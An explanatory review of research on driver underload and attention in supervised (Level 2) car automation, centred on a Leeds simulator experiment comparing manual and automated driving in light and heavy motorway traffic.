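# Driver underload in highly automated driving: how automation and traffic density affect attention, following distance and overtaking

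## What is left for the driver when the car steers and follows traffic?

Driver underload occurs when a person at the wheel has so little to do that they do it worse. It is a concern mainly in cars that steer and control their own speed but still need a person to watch them and step in. Ergonomists began studying driving automation in the early 1990s, according to Stanton's *Thematic Issue*. Most of the cars in this research combine adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping system.

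### Two devices and the work they leave over

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep a set gap when a slower vehicle appears ahead. ACC has been on sale in consumer cars since 1995, according to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), a review of experiments on drivers' workload and awareness. With ACC alone, the driver still steers, which requires looking at the road and correcting the wheel at least every three seconds.

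A lane-keeping system removes that tie. Jamson, Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds built one into a driving simulator, which they described in *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions* (2013). Its software projected a series of points onto the road ahead, weighted them by distance to calculate how far the car would stray from the desired path, and turned the wheel to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Lane keeping assistance, despite its similar name, only intervenes briefly when the car drifts out of its lane, and SAE International's *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024) does not class it as sustained automation.

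*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) divides driving into three layers. The control layer is moment-to-moment work with the wheel and pedals. The tactical layer includes changing lane, getting through a junction and avoiding an obstacle, and the strategic layer is the choice of route. ACC and lane keeping together take over the control layer. The driver keeps the tactical and strategic work and gains a new job, supervising the automation without the feel of the road that used to come through the hands and feet. Merat and Louw stress that this takes more than eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, because the driver must also understand when the situation calls for action.

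The Leeds car's ACC aimed for 70 mph and a gap of 1.5 seconds, and it could brake at no more than 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. At that rate a car needs about 16 seconds and 250 metres to stop from 70 mph, so on a real road the driver would have to react if traffic ahead stopped suddenly. The Leeds team arranged the simulated traffic so that the ACC could always handle it. The car also could not overtake. The driver had to switch the system off by pressing a button, braking or turning the wheel, then pull out, pass, move back and switch the system on again.

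### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The names in the table come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and most recent studies use them.

| Level | Name | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or intervenes briefly, at most | Drives |
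| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Supervises throughout and steps in when needed |
| 3 | Conditional | Drives under defined conditions | Need not watch, but takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | High | Drives under defined conditions | Has no part in keeping the car safe under those conditions |
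| 5 | Full | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Has no part in the driving |

ACC alone is Level 1. ACC with continuous lane centring is Level 2, called supervised automation from here on, and Level 3 is conditional automation. At Level 2 the person is still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to SAE International's chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). The current revision of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), changes the short descriptions to make the differences clearer, and the Level 2 description now includes "with continual driver supervision necessary".

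A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so a car can go from Level 2 to Level 0 when its driver touches the brake. The level also defines what the driver is supposed to do, whether or not the driver does it. Someone who stops watching the road while ACC is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Finding out whether real drivers fill the role requires observing them.

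### Two meanings of "highly automated"

Jamson, Merat and colleagues called the car in the Leeds experiment "fully-automated" in a 2011 conference paper, *Fully-Automated Driving*, but "highly-automated" in the 2013 article about the same car and the same 49 drivers. The car had ACC and lane keeping, and the driver's job was to supervise, which makes it Level 2. Before this experiment, Merat and Jamson had already used "highly automated" in *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?* to describe simulator work in CityMobil, a European research project.

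German researchers use "high automation" differently. In Gasser, Arzt and colleagues' *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, a project group of the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) reserved the term for a car that the driver need not monitor constantly. Such a car detects all its own limits and prompts the driver early enough to take over, which is close to SAE's Level 3. The group's term for a car like the one at Leeds was "partial automation". The Technical University of Munich's *Safety assessment of highly automated driving* follows the BASt usage. SAE, however, uses "high driving automation" for Level 4.

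How to read a result depends on whether the driver had to supervise the car. Reading a magazine is allowed in a car that is highly automated by BASt's definition, but in a Level 2 car it means neglecting supervision, the one continuous task the driver still has. Reviews can blur this distinction. De Winter and colleagues describe highly automated driving as a stage at which nobody has to watch the road permanently, but their review included any study in which the car controlled both steering and speed. Their averages therefore combine drivers who had to supervise with drivers who did not.

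The instructions drivers receive matter as much as the label given to the automation. Experimenters at Leeds asked drivers to hand control to the car as soon as they felt comfortable. They also offered films, magazines and hand-held games, which drivers could use when they felt it was appropriate. The system needed supervision, but the drivers were not strictly ordered to supervise it.

### Workload, attention, situation awareness and drowsiness

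Discussions of underload often conflate four things that can vary separately. Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person. Researchers usually ask drivers to rate it on a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, or give them a second task and count how much of it they finish, since drivers with little to do at the wheel should finish more. Attention is where the eyes and mind are directed, and supervisory attention is the part that goes to the road and the automation in order to notice when to step in.

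Situation awareness is knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers can test it by freezing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking the driver what was there. Drowsiness is a bodily state in which the driver is starting to fall asleep.

A driver absorbed in a film may be awake and mentally busy but unaware of the lorry ahead, while a driver watching an empty road may grow sleepy. Low workload is also ambiguous. Stanton argues that monitoring properly can demand more than driving by hand. If so, a supervising driver who reports very little workload may have stopped supervising.

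Underload is a concern because a driver watching a car that handles nearly every situation may have too little to do to stay attentive. When the car then meets something it cannot handle, the driver may notice late or respond badly.

### Measures of the driver's eyes

Percent road centre is the commonest stand-in for attention to the road. An eye-tracking camera records where the driver is looking many times a second, and software picks out the samples that belong to fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Analysts then find the place where the driver looks most often, draw a small circle around it and count:

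percent road centre = 100 × fixation samples inside the circle ÷ all fixation samples

If 4,200 of 6,000 samples fall inside the circle, the figure is 70%. Jamson and colleagues used a 6° circle. If 6° is the diameter, the circle is about ten metres across at a distance of 100 metres.

A low percent road centre does not always mean neglect, since a driver who checks the mirrors before changing lane is supervising well but lowers the figure with every glance. A high figure can also mislead. A driver can stare at the road and think of something else, and de Winter and colleagues note that a narrower spread of gaze can be a sign of higher workload. The circle is also centred wherever the driver looks most, so watching a long enough film could in principle move it to the screen, unless the analyst prevents this.

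PERCLOS measures drowsiness. It is the share of a time window during which the eyes are closed or nearly closed:

PERCLOS = time with eyes closed beyond a threshold ÷ length of the window

The Leeds team calculated PERCLOS over a moving window of 180 seconds, counting an eye as closed when it was at least 75% shut. Nine seconds of closure give a PERCLOS of 0.05, or 5%. The measure cannot detect that an alert driver is distracted by a phone, and it can wrongly indicate drowsiness when a driver's eyelids are lowered only because they are looking down. A single four-second closure yields a PERCLOS of just 0.02, although a car at 70 mph travels 125 metres in that time.

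### Measures of the gap ahead

Time headway expresses following distance in seconds:

time headway = gap to the vehicle ahead ÷ own speed

At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a gap of 47 metres is a headway of 1.5 seconds. Headway measures how much time the follower has if the leader brakes hard, but not whether the gap is closing. With ACC on, it also reflects the controller's setting more than the driver's decisions. Jamson and colleagues raise this problem about speed and lane position as well.

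Time-to-collision fills part of the gap, because it depends on the difference between the two speeds:

time-to-collision = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

If the follower is driving at 70 mph and the leader, 47 metres ahead, is doing 60, the gap shrinks by about 4.5 metres every second and the time-to-collision is 10.5 seconds. The formula applies only while the follower is faster, and it assumes that neither car changes speed. A car travelling half a second behind another at the same speed has no time-to-collision, though its driver could hardly avoid a crash if the leader braked sharply.

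To turn this moving quantity into one number per journey, researchers use time-exposed time-to-collision:

time-exposed time-to-collision = 100 × time spent below a chosen threshold ÷ total journey time

A driver who spends 90 seconds of a 20-minute drive below the threshold scores 7.5%. The main Leeds threshold was 20 seconds, which is high. The follower in the example above is well below it, but may only be approaching a slower car before overtaking. A second spent 19 seconds from impact has the same weight in the score as a second spent one second from impact. The score can also fall just because a driver stops overtaking and stays behind the traffic, which matters when automation changes how often people overtake.

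### Light and heavy traffic in common units

Traffic studies describe how busy a road is in two ways. Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, and density is the number on a kilometre of lane at one moment. Speed connects them:

density = flow ÷ average speed

Jamson and colleagues called their experimental factor "traffic density" but set it as a flow of 500 vehicles per hour per lane for light traffic and 1,500 for heavy. At 70 mph (112.7 km/h), the light flow works out to about 4.4 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, or one every 225 metres, and the heavy flow to 13.3 per kilometre. Heavy traffic rarely keeps that speed, though. The same 1,500 vehicles per hour works out to 18.6 per kilometre at 50 mph and about 47 in a crawl at 20 mph. Without a speed, a flow figure therefore doesn't show whether the road was busy but moving or close to a jam. The speed of the heavy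 traffic in the Leeds simulation rose and fell, so any single density for it is an approximation.

Time between vehicles is easier to work out because the calculation doesn't require their speed. At a flow of 500 vehicles per hour, one passes a given point every 7.2 seconds on average, compared with every 2.4 seconds at 1,500 per hour, measured from front bumper to front bumper. In light traffic, an ACC system set to 1.5 seconds would therefore have no vehicle to follow much of the time.

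Some studies count vehicles across the whole carriageway instead of per lane. At Leeds, the light traffic condition on a three-lane motorway is 1,500 vehicles per hour in total, and the heavy condition is 1,500 per hour in each lane.

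## Is supervising too little work, and does that impair drivers?

Concern about underload rests on the claims that automation lowers a driver's workload and that a low workload makes people perform worse. Either claim could be true without the other. A supervising driver might have little to do and do it well, or might work hard and still miss things. The second claim is older and was first made about people working in radar rooms and industrial plants, long before ordinary cars could steer themselves.

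### Bainbridge's ironies and the decline of vigilance

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators who seldom control the process by hand lose the skill, and they know less about its current state than they would if they were in control. Yet they have to step in when something unusual has happened. The problem gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because the operator gets less practice.

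Bainbridge added that even a well-motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The evidence came from Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Later researchers found the same decline in many monitoring tasks. *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1974 review by Teichner in which at least half of the eventual loss had occurred within 15 minutes. The average car journey in Europe and the United States lasts 20 to 30 minutes.

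Vigilance also declines in simulated automated driving, even though a motorway gives people more to look at than a blank dial. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute automated drive, and the participants detected fewer as the drive went on.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The older explanation is that monotony leaves the watcher with too little stimulation. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue nearly the opposite in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). In their view, watching for rare events uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them, and people who do such tasks rate the workload as high. If they are right, "underload" is the wrong name for the problem, because drivers who stop noticing things after half an hour of supervising have had too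 much tedious work.

### Passive fatigue

Desmond and Hancock offered another explanation in *Active and Passive Fatigue States* (2001). Active fatigue comes from making continuous corrections for a long time, as when holding a car straight in gusty wind, while passive fatigue comes from watching for a long time with hardly anything to do. Passively fatigued drivers lose interest in the task and put less effort into it.

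Saxby, Matthews and colleagues induced both kinds of fatigue in the simulator experiments of *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013). Some students drove through wind gusts, some sat in a car that drove itself, and others drove normally. Those in the automated car reported large falls in engagement. In the second experiment, with 168 students, they were also the only group to brake and steer more slowly in an emergency.

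Their workload ratings showed little sign of this. In the second experiment, the automated group rated its workload at 27% of the scale and the manual group rated its own at 29%, according to a table in de Winter and colleagues' 2014 review. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that in the first experiment the ratings differed only among students who had driven for 50 minutes, not 10 or 30. Passive fatigue therefore supports the idea that having too little to do can impair a driver, but a low workload rating is a poor way to detect it. Drowsiness is a related risk, and the Leeds drivers had their eyes closed for more of the time when the car drove itself.

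### Malleable attentional resources theory

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, looked for a more general mechanism than fatigue. They started from the capacity model that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1973, in which attention is a limited pool and performance suffers when tasks drain it. Workload is then the share of the pool that the tasks require:

workload = demand of the tasks ÷ attentional capacity

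Young and Stanton proposed that attentional capacity shrinks when a task becomes less demanding, an idea they called malleable attentional resources theory. Researchers had already accepted that capacity might change with age, mood or arousal. The theory offers a reason why people might do an easier task worse, which is hard to explain if capacity is fixed, because an easier task would then only leave more attention to spare.

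Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a driver has 100 units of attention, and that driving by hand takes 60 and supervising takes 20. If capacity stays fixed, the supervising driver has 80 units to spare. If capacity shrinks to 70 during supervision, the driver has 50 to spare, which is still more than the 40 left when driving by hand, so the driver can do more of a second task. But a sudden hazard that needs 75 units would exceed the supervising driver's capacity, although the same person could have coped with it while driving by hand.

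Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator and published the results in *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002). Participants drove at four levels of automation: by hand, with ACC, with automatic steering, and with both. A corner of the screen showed pairs of rotated figures, and the drivers judged whether the two figures in each pair were the same, but only when driving left them time. The experimenters also recorded the drivers' eye movements and added up the seconds spent looking at the figures. From these they calculated a ratio:

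attention ratio = correct judgements ÷ seconds spent looking at the figures

Drivers judged many more pairs when the car steered. In a 2007 paper by Young and Stanton that used the same kind of task, 30 expert drivers solved an average of 108.5 pairs when driving manually, 111.3 with ACC and 214.3 when the car also steered. In the 2002 test, however, looking time grew faster than the number of correct judgements, so the attention ratio fell as automation increased. Young and Stanton concluded that the drivers' capacity had shrunk.

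This conclusion holds only if a second of looking always carries the same amount of effort, which is doubtful. Someone steering by hand can glance at the figures, then keep comparing them from memory while watching the road. The ratio leaves out that thinking time, which makes manual drivers look more efficient than they are. When the car steers, the driver has no need to hurry and can double-check an answer or just rest their eyes on the screen. If a driver gets 100 pairs right in 200 seconds of looking when steering by hand, and 200 pairs right in 500 seconds when the car steers, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per second, but the cause could be a smaller capacity or a more relaxed pace.

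The ratio also describes how people handled the figures, while the theory is about how they would drive. A stronger test would present the figures at a fixed, fast pace, or measure how well drivers respond to a hazard they are already looking at. The 2002 experiment is compatible with shrinking capacity but does not establish it.

### The case that drivers spend their attention elsewhere

On the rival account, capacity stays the same and the driver chooses how to use the part that steering no longer takes up, which may go to the scenery, a passenger or a phone. Vasta and Biondi favour a version of this account, the self-regulation hypothesis, which holds that drivers try to keep their workload near a comfortable level, so they end a call before a difficult manoeuvre and pick up the phone at a red light.

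If so, drivers with a reason to watch the road should watch it well, even when they have little to do. Several experiments in de Winter and colleagues' review fit this prediction. Soldiers in an automated convoy, told to spot as many targets as possible, found 47% of them, compared with 39% when they drove by hand. In two simulator experiments, drivers reacted faster to arrows on the screen when the car was driving (1.80 against 1.94 seconds in one, 1.35 against 1.97 in the other) and missed fewer of them. But in a 2003 experiment by Cha, drivers took longer to respond to a red lamp with automation (1.73 seconds) than without it (1.06 seconds), and many complained of drowsiness, although each session lasted only about ten minutes.

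Having little to do at the controls therefore does not necessarily impair a driver. But searching for targets is demanding and could have kept the drivers' capacity from shrinking, so these experiments do not refute Young and Stanton.

Varying the traffic is a better way to tell the explanations apart, because it changes how demanding supervision is without changing what the car does. Each explanation implies a different effect on a driver who enters heavier traffic.

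| Explanation | As traffic gradually thickens | If a hazard appears suddenly after a quiet stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity shrinks with demand | Capacity grows back, so the driver does better on the road and also gets more done per second on a second task | The driver responds badly even with eyes on the road, until capacity recovers |
| Attention goes elsewhere | The driver notices the traffic, drops the side activity and looks at the road | The driver responds normally if looking at the road, and late if not |
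| Passive fatigue | The extra activity restores some engagement, though probably less after a long drive | The response is slower the longer the quiet stretch has lasted |
| Watching drains mental resources | The driver has more vehicles to check, so the strain increases | The driver is more likely to miss the hazard the longer the watch has lasted |

If drivers look at the road more in heavy traffic, that could be either because their capacity shrinks when they have little to do or because they spend their attention elsewhere. A better test would use drivers who are awake, are already looking at the road and have had little to do for a while. If they reacted more slowly, that would point to shrunken capacity, since a habit of looking elsewhere would not slow a driver who is already watching the road.

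### Workload ratings, mostly from simulators

The best-known evidence that automation lowers workload comes from the 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues. They collected 32 studies in which drivers rated their workload on a questionnaire, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%. The average was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with ACC and 22.7% when the car also steered. All 15 studies that compared manual driving with ACC plus automated steering found lower workload ratings with the automation.

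One research group's experiments account for much of the drop. In the review's table, average ratings fell from 61% to 15% in the six experiments by Young and Stanton that made this comparison, and from 38% to 28% in the other nine. Young and Stanton's drivers also had to judge pairs of figures, so their ratings for manual driving covered two competing visual tasks.

Vasta and Biondi found the same pattern in a newer set of 41 studies of supervised automation, published between 2012 and 2024. When drivers did a second task in both modes, they rated driving by hand as clearly more demanding than supervising the automation, by 0.58 standard deviations. Without a second task, the difference was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Much of the relief that drivers report may therefore come from being able to do something else more easily, rather than from supervising being light work.

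The other headline figures in the 2014 review also need care. Drivers completed 112% as many tasks on an in-vehicle display with ACC as they did when driving by hand, and 261% as many when the car also steered. The second figure averages nine experiments, seven of them from Stanton and Young's group, with results ranging from 155% to 533% and a median of 210%. All the tasks required looking at a screen. Drivers who don't have to steer can keep looking at it, so they would complete more tasks even if they had no more mental capacity. The advantage disappears with tasks that leave the eyes free. In one experiment, 49 drivers played Twenty Questions, a spoken guessing game, about equally well whether or not the car was driving itself.

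ACC alone reduces workload less. For *Driver behaviour with adaptive cruise control* (2005), Stanton and Young had people drive a simulator manually and with ACC, at three traffic densities. Workload and stress were lower with ACC, but so was situation awareness. In a 2005 experiment by Ma and Kaber, however, drivers were more aware with ACC, correctly answering 83% of questions about their surroundings, compared with 68% without it. Lower workload can evidently accompany either better or worse awareness, depending on how drivers use the attention it frees.

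### Detection tasks in real cars

Ratings depend on how well people can judge their own effort, but a detection task doesn't rely on that judgment. The driver presses a button in response to a simple signal every few seconds. Drivers respond more slowly and miss more signals when the main task takes more mental effort. If the signal is a sound or a vibration, they can keep their eyes on the road.

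Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, used this method at the University of Utah in a project for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. They recruited 30 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation and taped a small vibrating device to each driver's forearm. Each drove one of five production cars on two interstates near Salt Lake City, once by hand and once with the automation on. Interstate 15 was straight and busy, and Interstate 80 wound through mountains. The drivers then took the car home, commuted in it for six to eight weeks, and repeated the test.

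Drivers reacted more slowly when supervising automation than when driving by hand. In the first session, they took 431 milliseconds to respond to a signal when driving by hand on Interstate 15 and 476 when supervising. On Interstate 80, they took 435 and 483. Over both sessions, response times were roughly 75 milliseconds longer when driving by hand than when sitting in a parked car, and supervising added about 40 more. Drivers also missed slightly more signals when supervising. Strayer and colleagues concluded that supervising was more demanding than driving by hand and that drivers may have given the road more attention while supervising than while steering.

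The brain recordings from the same drives do not confirm this. Scalp electrodes recorded no difference between supervising and driving by hand, either in a rhythm that gets stronger with mental effort or in one that gets stronger as people disengage from what they see. This counts against both extra effort and disengagement. The drivers also had to press the button against the steering wheel, so they could have responded later if they had let a hand drift away from the wheel during automated driving.

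The Utah highways differed in curves as well as traffic. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) came closer to comparing traffic levels in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*. They tested 16 people in a Tesla Model S with Level 2 Autopilot. Half owned a Tesla and used Autopilot regularly, and the others had never used driving automation. The busy road was part of the Amsterdam ring, with many junctions and about 1,300 vehicles per hour per lane. The quiet road was a straight motorway with 700 to 750. Both flows lie between the light and heavy traffic of the Leeds experiment. The experimenters repeatedly told the drivers to stay attentive, and an instructor sat beside them. Drivers pressed a button when they heard a tone, and rated their workload after each drive.

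| Road | Drivers | Rated workload by hand | Rated workload supervising | Reaction time by hand | Reaction time supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Tesla owners | 48% | 24% | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Busy | Newcomers | 43% | 43% | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Quiet | Tesla owners | 32% | 10% | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Quiet | Newcomers | 30% | 25% | 420 ms | 451 ms |

Tesla owners felt that Autopilot saved them a great deal of work, and newcomers felt almost no difference. But supervising slowed drivers' reactions by an average of 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one. The difference between the roads fell just short of statistical significance, with usable reaction times from only 14 people. The rules also differed, since drivers could overtake slow traffic on the busy road but had to stay in the right-hand lane on the quiet one, usually behind a lorry. Even so, both ratings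 and reaction times indicate that supervising became harder in heavier traffic.

Vasta and Biondi warn, however, that a slow button press can also come from a driver who has too little to do and whose attention has drifted. Stapel and colleagues rejected this explanation for their own drivers. Sleepiness ratings were no higher with Autopilot on, and reactions did not slow as a drive went on. The slowing was also greater in busy traffic, where underload should be least likely. Their automated drives lasted only about ten minutes, though. In hour-long simulator drives that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021, supervising drivers became slower than manual drivers only after 40 minutes, and fatigue is a more natural explanation for that.

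The 2025 meta-analysis found no overall difference in workload between supervising and driving by hand. Workload was slightly higher for supervising, by 0.13 standard deviations, when measured with detection tasks and similar methods. Drivers' own ratings were lower for supervising, but not reliably, and they varied widely from study to study. The nine professional drivers whom Heikoop and colleagues observed on British motorways rated their workload in a Tesla at only 19%, and the rating fell over time. In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, eight people tried three Level 2 cars on public roads and found them more work than driving by hand. Drivers in a 2016 study by Banks and Stanton also rated automated driving as more work, at 42% compared with 27% for manual driving. However, they had only nine minutes with a prototype that also suggested when to overtake,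 and using an unfamiliar or awkward system adds to the workload.

The claim that automation lowers workload is therefore best supported for the workload that experienced users perceive. It is weakly supported for drivers who are actually supervising, at least on short drives with an experimenter in the car. Stapel and colleagues describe the load on their attentive drivers as healthy, slightly higher than in ordinary driving.

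### Why supervising can feel easier than it is

The Tesla owners rated their workload on the busy road at half its manual level, but their reactions to the tone became slower. This may be partly because the tone task mainly measures mental load, while the questionnaire also covers physical effort, time pressure and frustration, and a car that steers and brakes relieves the driver of much of that. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the owners' ratings of mental demand fell as well.

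Steering may also take less thought than it seems to. Experienced drivers keep their lane and their distance largely out of habit, so automating these tasks frees little mental capacity. Supervising is not habitual in the same way. The driver still has to follow the traffic, and must also judge whether the car has noticed what matters and is about to do the right thing. Busy traffic requires more of these judgements. As Stapel and colleagues point out, malleable attentional resources theory does not explain these reaction times. Even a reduced capacity should leave a driver with more to spare than before, as in the invented example above, so reactions to the tone should have become faster.

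Stapel and colleagues suspect that drivers misjudge how much they are doing. Drivers who steer badly can see the car wander, but when they supervise badly they usually see nothing go wrong, so they have little to judge their effort by. The owners may also have been generous in their ratings, since the experimenters recruited them through a forum for Tesla drivers.

Drivers who find supervising easy are likely to think they have more attention to spare than they do. In Utah, weeks of practice cut the extra reaction time on the straight highway from 45 milliseconds to 20, but hardly changed it on the mountain road. The drivers may have become better at supervising on the easier road, or they may have been doing less of it. Strayer and colleagues favour the second explanation, and also found that the cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by. If they are right, drivers could bring about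 underload themselves by supervising less because it feels easy.

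## What did the Leeds experiment find in light and heavy traffic?

At Leeds, Hamish Jamson, Natasha Merat, Oliver Carsten and Frank Lai let 49 people choose between watching the road and watching a film, in both light and heavy traffic. Stapel and colleagues kept telling their Tesla drivers to stay attentive, so their test could not show what drivers do without reminders. Stanton and Young had already varied traffic density for drivers using ACC alone, but the Leeds car also steered.

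The experiment was part of a project on how drivers' awareness and behaviour change as assistance systems take over more of the driving, according to the University of Leeds' *Effects of Automated Systems on Safety (EASY)*. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funding body, paid for it. Nearly all the numbers in the 2011 conference paper and the 2013 article agree, but heart rate, journey time and average speed appear only in the conference paper.

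### A motorway drive with films on offer

Drivers sat in a Jaguar cab inside a dome four metres across. Projectors filled 250° of the view ahead, and small screens replaced the side mirrors. The dome could tilt, and slide up to five metres, so drivers felt the car brake and steer. Jamson and colleagues considered this movement important because earlier experiments on automation had typically used simulators that stood still.

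The team advertised in the local press and on the simulator's website for paid participants who drove more than 6,000 miles a year. Those who took part were about 37 years old on average, had held a licence for more than 17 years and drove roughly 9,000 miles a year. None had taken part in an earlier study of automation in this simulator. They had 15 to 20 minutes to get used to the system.

Each person then made two drives of about 45 minutes on a three-lane motorway, one by hand and one with automation available. Each drive included 20.4 miles of light traffic, at 500 vehicles per hour per lane, and 20.4 miles of heavy traffic, at 1,500. In the 6.8 miles between them, the simulator changed the traffic without the driver noticing. The order of the drives and traffic levels varied from person to person. Everyone drove in all four combinations of drive and traffic level, so the analysis could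 compare each driver with themselves, and an unusually sleepy or attentive person would not distort the result.

A small panel below the speedometer lit up when the automation was on. The experimenters asked drivers to imagine a leisurely trip to a particular junction. Besides the magazines and games, drivers could listen to the radio or watch a choice of films and television programmes on a screen in the middle of the dashboard. A researcher in the control room logged how long they spent on each activity.

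Drivers could choose whether to use the automation, and neither paper reports how much of the automated drive they spent with it on. The results for that drive therefore include any stretches they drove by hand, such as when they overtook.

### Average results with and without automation

These are the averages over both traffic levels. The left-lane figures are what remains after subtracting the other two lanes from 100%.

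| Measure | Driving by hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Percent road centre | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Film playing | 2.6% of the time | 32.5% of the time |
| Radio on | 41.1% of the time | 54.1% of the time |
| PERCLOS | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Heart rate | 82.1 beats per minute | 75.6 beats per minute |
| Time in the left (slow) lane | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| Time in the middle lane | 49.5% | 71.5% |
| Time in the right (fast) lane | 32.3% | 13.3% |
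| Time to drive 20.4 miles | 1,029 seconds | 1,101 seconds |
| Average speed | 72.0 mph | 66.9 mph |
| Time with time-to-collision under 20 seconds | 8.26% | 5.82% |

Drivers looked at the road much less with automation. In an average minute of fixations, they spent about 45 seconds on the road centre when driving by hand and 32 seconds with automation. One obvious reason is the films, which played for about a minute of a 45-minute manual drive and nearly 15 minutes of an automated one. The log recorded only when a film was playing, not whether the driver was watching it.

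Films are unlikely to be the only reason drivers looked less at the road. *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012) reports a second experiment from the same project. It also had 49 drivers, but they were different people, nearly all men and about ten years older on average. The experimenters told them that the automation was 100% reliable but that they should still take due care. Twenty-four of them never played a film, and they too looked less at the road centre as the car took over more of the driving. However, everyone drove by hand first and with full automation last, so boredom with the road may have contributed.

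Carsten and colleagues also define the road centre as a circle with a radius of 6°. If the other experiment used the same circle, it was 12° across, or about 21 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres. A driver looking at almost anything on the carriageway ahead would still be looking inside it, so the drop to 54% would reflect drivers looking away from the road ahead, whether at the film, the mirrors or the scenery.

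PERCLOS doubled with automation but remained low. Over the 180-second window, drivers had their eyes closed for an average of 3.2 seconds when driving by hand and 6.8 seconds with automation. Meyer and Llaneras (2022), in *Behavioral Indicators of Drowsy Driving*, classed drivers as alert when PERCLOS was below 5% and drowsy when it was above 10%, using a 150-second window. By that standard, the average Leeds driver was still alert with automation, at 3.8%. However, the group could include a few very sleepy drivers. The average would also be 3.8% if 44 drivers had a PERCLOS of 2% and five had one of 20%.

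The slower heartbeat fits the idea that drivers had less to do. Jamson and colleagues suggested that automated driving might also be less stressful, but noted that heart rate responds to physical and mental effort as well as stress. Drivers who no longer turn the wheel or work the pedals would have a slower pulse even if they were just as tense. Neither paper includes a workload questionnaire that could help separate these explanations.

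### Staying in the middle lane

In Britain, drivers keep left and overtake on the right. With automation, the share of time drivers spent in the right-hand lane was 19 percentage points lower, and the share in the middle lane was 22 points higher. There were plenty of opportunities to overtake, but Jamson and colleagues concluded that drivers were reluctant to switch the system off, overtake by hand and switch it on again, and accepted a longer journey instead.

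Time in a lane is only a rough guide to overtaking. A car in the middle lane can pass slower vehicles on its left without changing lane, and a car that stays in the right-hand lane for five minutes may have made only one manoeuvre. The papers do not give the number of lane changes.

The automation's set speed also made the journey slower. People driving by hand averaged 72 mph, above the speed limit, while the automation's default target was 70 mph. At exactly 70 mph, a car would take 1,049 seconds to cover the 20.4 miles, 20 seconds longer than the average manual driver took. Unless people changed the default, the set speed would have caused at least 20 seconds of the 72-second delay even without traffic. The remaining 52 seconds or so is a better estimate of the time drivers lost behind slower traffic.

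The delay might have been shorter if drivers had been in a hurry. Jamson and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have been more willing to stay behind slower traffic because they were imagining a leisurely trip, had been encouraged to use the automation and were new to it. Later experiments on overtaking have used other systems and instructions.

### Interactions between automation and traffic

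The averages above combine light and heavy traffic. To find out whether traffic changed the effect of automation, Jamson and colleagues looked for interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. With two levels of each, the interaction is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (automated in heavy traffic − automated in light traffic) − (manual in heavy traffic − manual in light traffic)

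In an invented example, percent road centre is 74.5% in both light and heavy traffic when people drive manually. With automation, it is 51% in light traffic and 57% in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic adds six percentage points with automation and none in manual driving, so the interaction is six points. If heavy traffic added six points in both cases, the interaction would be zero, even though traffic had an effect.

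The real percent road centre results had the same pattern as this example. Traffic made no difference to how much drivers looked at the road centre when they drove manually. With automation, they looked at it more in heavy traffic than in light traffic, but still less than when they drove manually.

Drowsiness followed a similar pattern. Manual drivers had the same PERCLOS in light and heavy traffic, while automated drivers had their eyes closed less in heavy traffic. Jamson and colleagues report that automated drivers were still drowsier than manual ones. If this was also true in heavy traffic, automated drivers' average PERCLOS in light traffic was between 0.038 and 0.058, since their average across both traffic levels was 0.038 and the manual average was 0.018.

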